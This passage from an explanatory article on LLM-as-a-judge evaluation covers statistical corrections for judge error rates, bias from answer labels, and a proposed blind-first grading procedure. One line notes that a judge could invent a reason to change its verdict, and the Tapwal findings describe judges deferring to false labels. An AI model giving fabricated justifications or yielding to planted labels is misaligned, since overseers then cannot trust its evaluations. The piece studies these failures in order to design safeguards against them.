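If a judge makes errors at a known rate, statistics can correct the overall result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, apply a method that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. People first check a sample of the judge's verdicts, called the calibration set. This gives two rates: q₁, the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and q₀, the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the judge passes a share p of all the answers in the real evaluation, the estimated share that is truly correct is:

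θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In one example, the judge passes 90 per cent of correct answers and fails 70 per cent of wrong ones. If it passes 60 per cent of all answers, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, so the raw score was ten percentage points too high. This judge's raw score is too high when the true share is below 75 per cent and too low when it is above.

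Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average error in the estimated win rates close to zero for all six models. But the confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so the method could not separate models of similar quality. None of the seven judges they examined on this benchmark was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human verdicts alone.

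The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the real evaluation, though the share of correct answers can differ. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that people normally use the same judge and prompt for both. But a label changes the prompt, so if the real items have labels and the calibration items did not, q₀ and q₁ describe how the judge behaves on unlabeled items.

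The next example uses invented rates. Two systems are equally accurate, but one system's answers carry an "expert" label, which makes the judge accept both right and wrong answers five percentage points more often.

| | No label | Labelled "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answers passed | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers passed | 30% | 35% |
| All answers passed | 60% | 65% |
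| After a correction fitted without labels | 50% | 58% |

The correction gives the right result for the unlabelled system, but it increases the labelled system's false lead from 5 points in the raw scores to 8. This happens because it divides the extra passes by 0.6, as if they were genuine successes.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of failure without using labels. The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, which measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. At 0.09, a one-point error in the share passed becomes an error of about 11 points after correction. Using a shared correction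 for the two models on these questions ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models before trusting a shared correction, and warns that a difference near zero is not enough to justify one. In the invented example, J is 0.6 in both columns despite the label's effect, because the label raised q₁ and lowered q₀ by the same amount. Anyone checking for label effects should therefore compare each rate separately.

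Lee and colleagues also describe a version that fits a separate correction for each level of a factor that affects the judge, such as answer length, and then averages the results. Each label could be treated as a level in the same way, although nobody has reported trying this. It would need human-checked items for every label. Lee and colleagues used 200 in total in their simulations, so three labels might require 600. Removing the labels would usually take less work. Even a good correction adjusts only the overall share and doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

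### When the judge needs the earlier verdict

Some prior information is worth keeping. A human reviewer may have noticed a fault that the judge would miss, and Brown and colleagues argue for judges that use such reviews well instead of never seeing them. Their one-line warning protected many correct verdicts but also prevented corrections. Changing the order might preserve more of both:

1. The judge grades the work without seeing the earlier verdict, and records its own verdict, its confidence and the evidence for each requirement.
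2. A program saves that record where the judge can't edit it.
3. A second call shows the judge the work, its record and the earlier verdict. The judge may change its verdict only by citing a new observation or a specific error in its record.
4. A program or a person checks the citation. If it doesn't hold up, the blind verdict stands or the case goes to a person.

Grading first should reduce under-investigation, because the judge completes an investigation before anyone tells it what to expect. The demand for new evidence is meant to reduce over-trust, in which the judge has the right evidence and defers anyway. A judge could still invent a reason, so the procedure needs the final check. The second call includes the work itself because, in Singh's experiment, judges that received only their own notes agreed with people less often.

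In many of the helpful changes that Brown and colleagues examined, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had. A rule that accepted only new observations would block those changes, so step 3 also lets the judge point to an error in its record. Step 3 would still block helpful changes in which the judge simply adopted a verdict that happened to be right.

If the reviewer's accuracy is known, the second call may be unnecessary. A program could combine the two verdicts using the odds formula used earlier to work out how much a label should count. The judge would never see the review, so it couldn't defer to it. The calculation is reliable only if the judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and the judge and the reviewer don't tend to make the same mistakes.

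Nobody has tested the blind-first order, and the nearest evidence is partly discouraging. Tapwal and colleagues showed judges false labels and then corrected them. Judges in the plain set-up changed most of their verdicts, while those using proof-before-preference, which locks the judge's notes, changed far fewer. These judges started from a false label rather than a blind grade, but the result suggests that judges readily change an earlier verdict unless something ties it to the evidence.

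In a direct test, the same judge would grade the same items under three conditions: with no earlier verdict, with the verdict visible from the start, and with the verdict revealed after a blind grade. The earlier verdicts should be right about as often as real reviewers are, so that the test measures both the errors that delaying the verdict prevents and the corrections it loses. If the delay cut harmful flips from 18 to 9 per cent, the test would need about 220 items that the judge had graded correctly and the reviewer wrongly to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.
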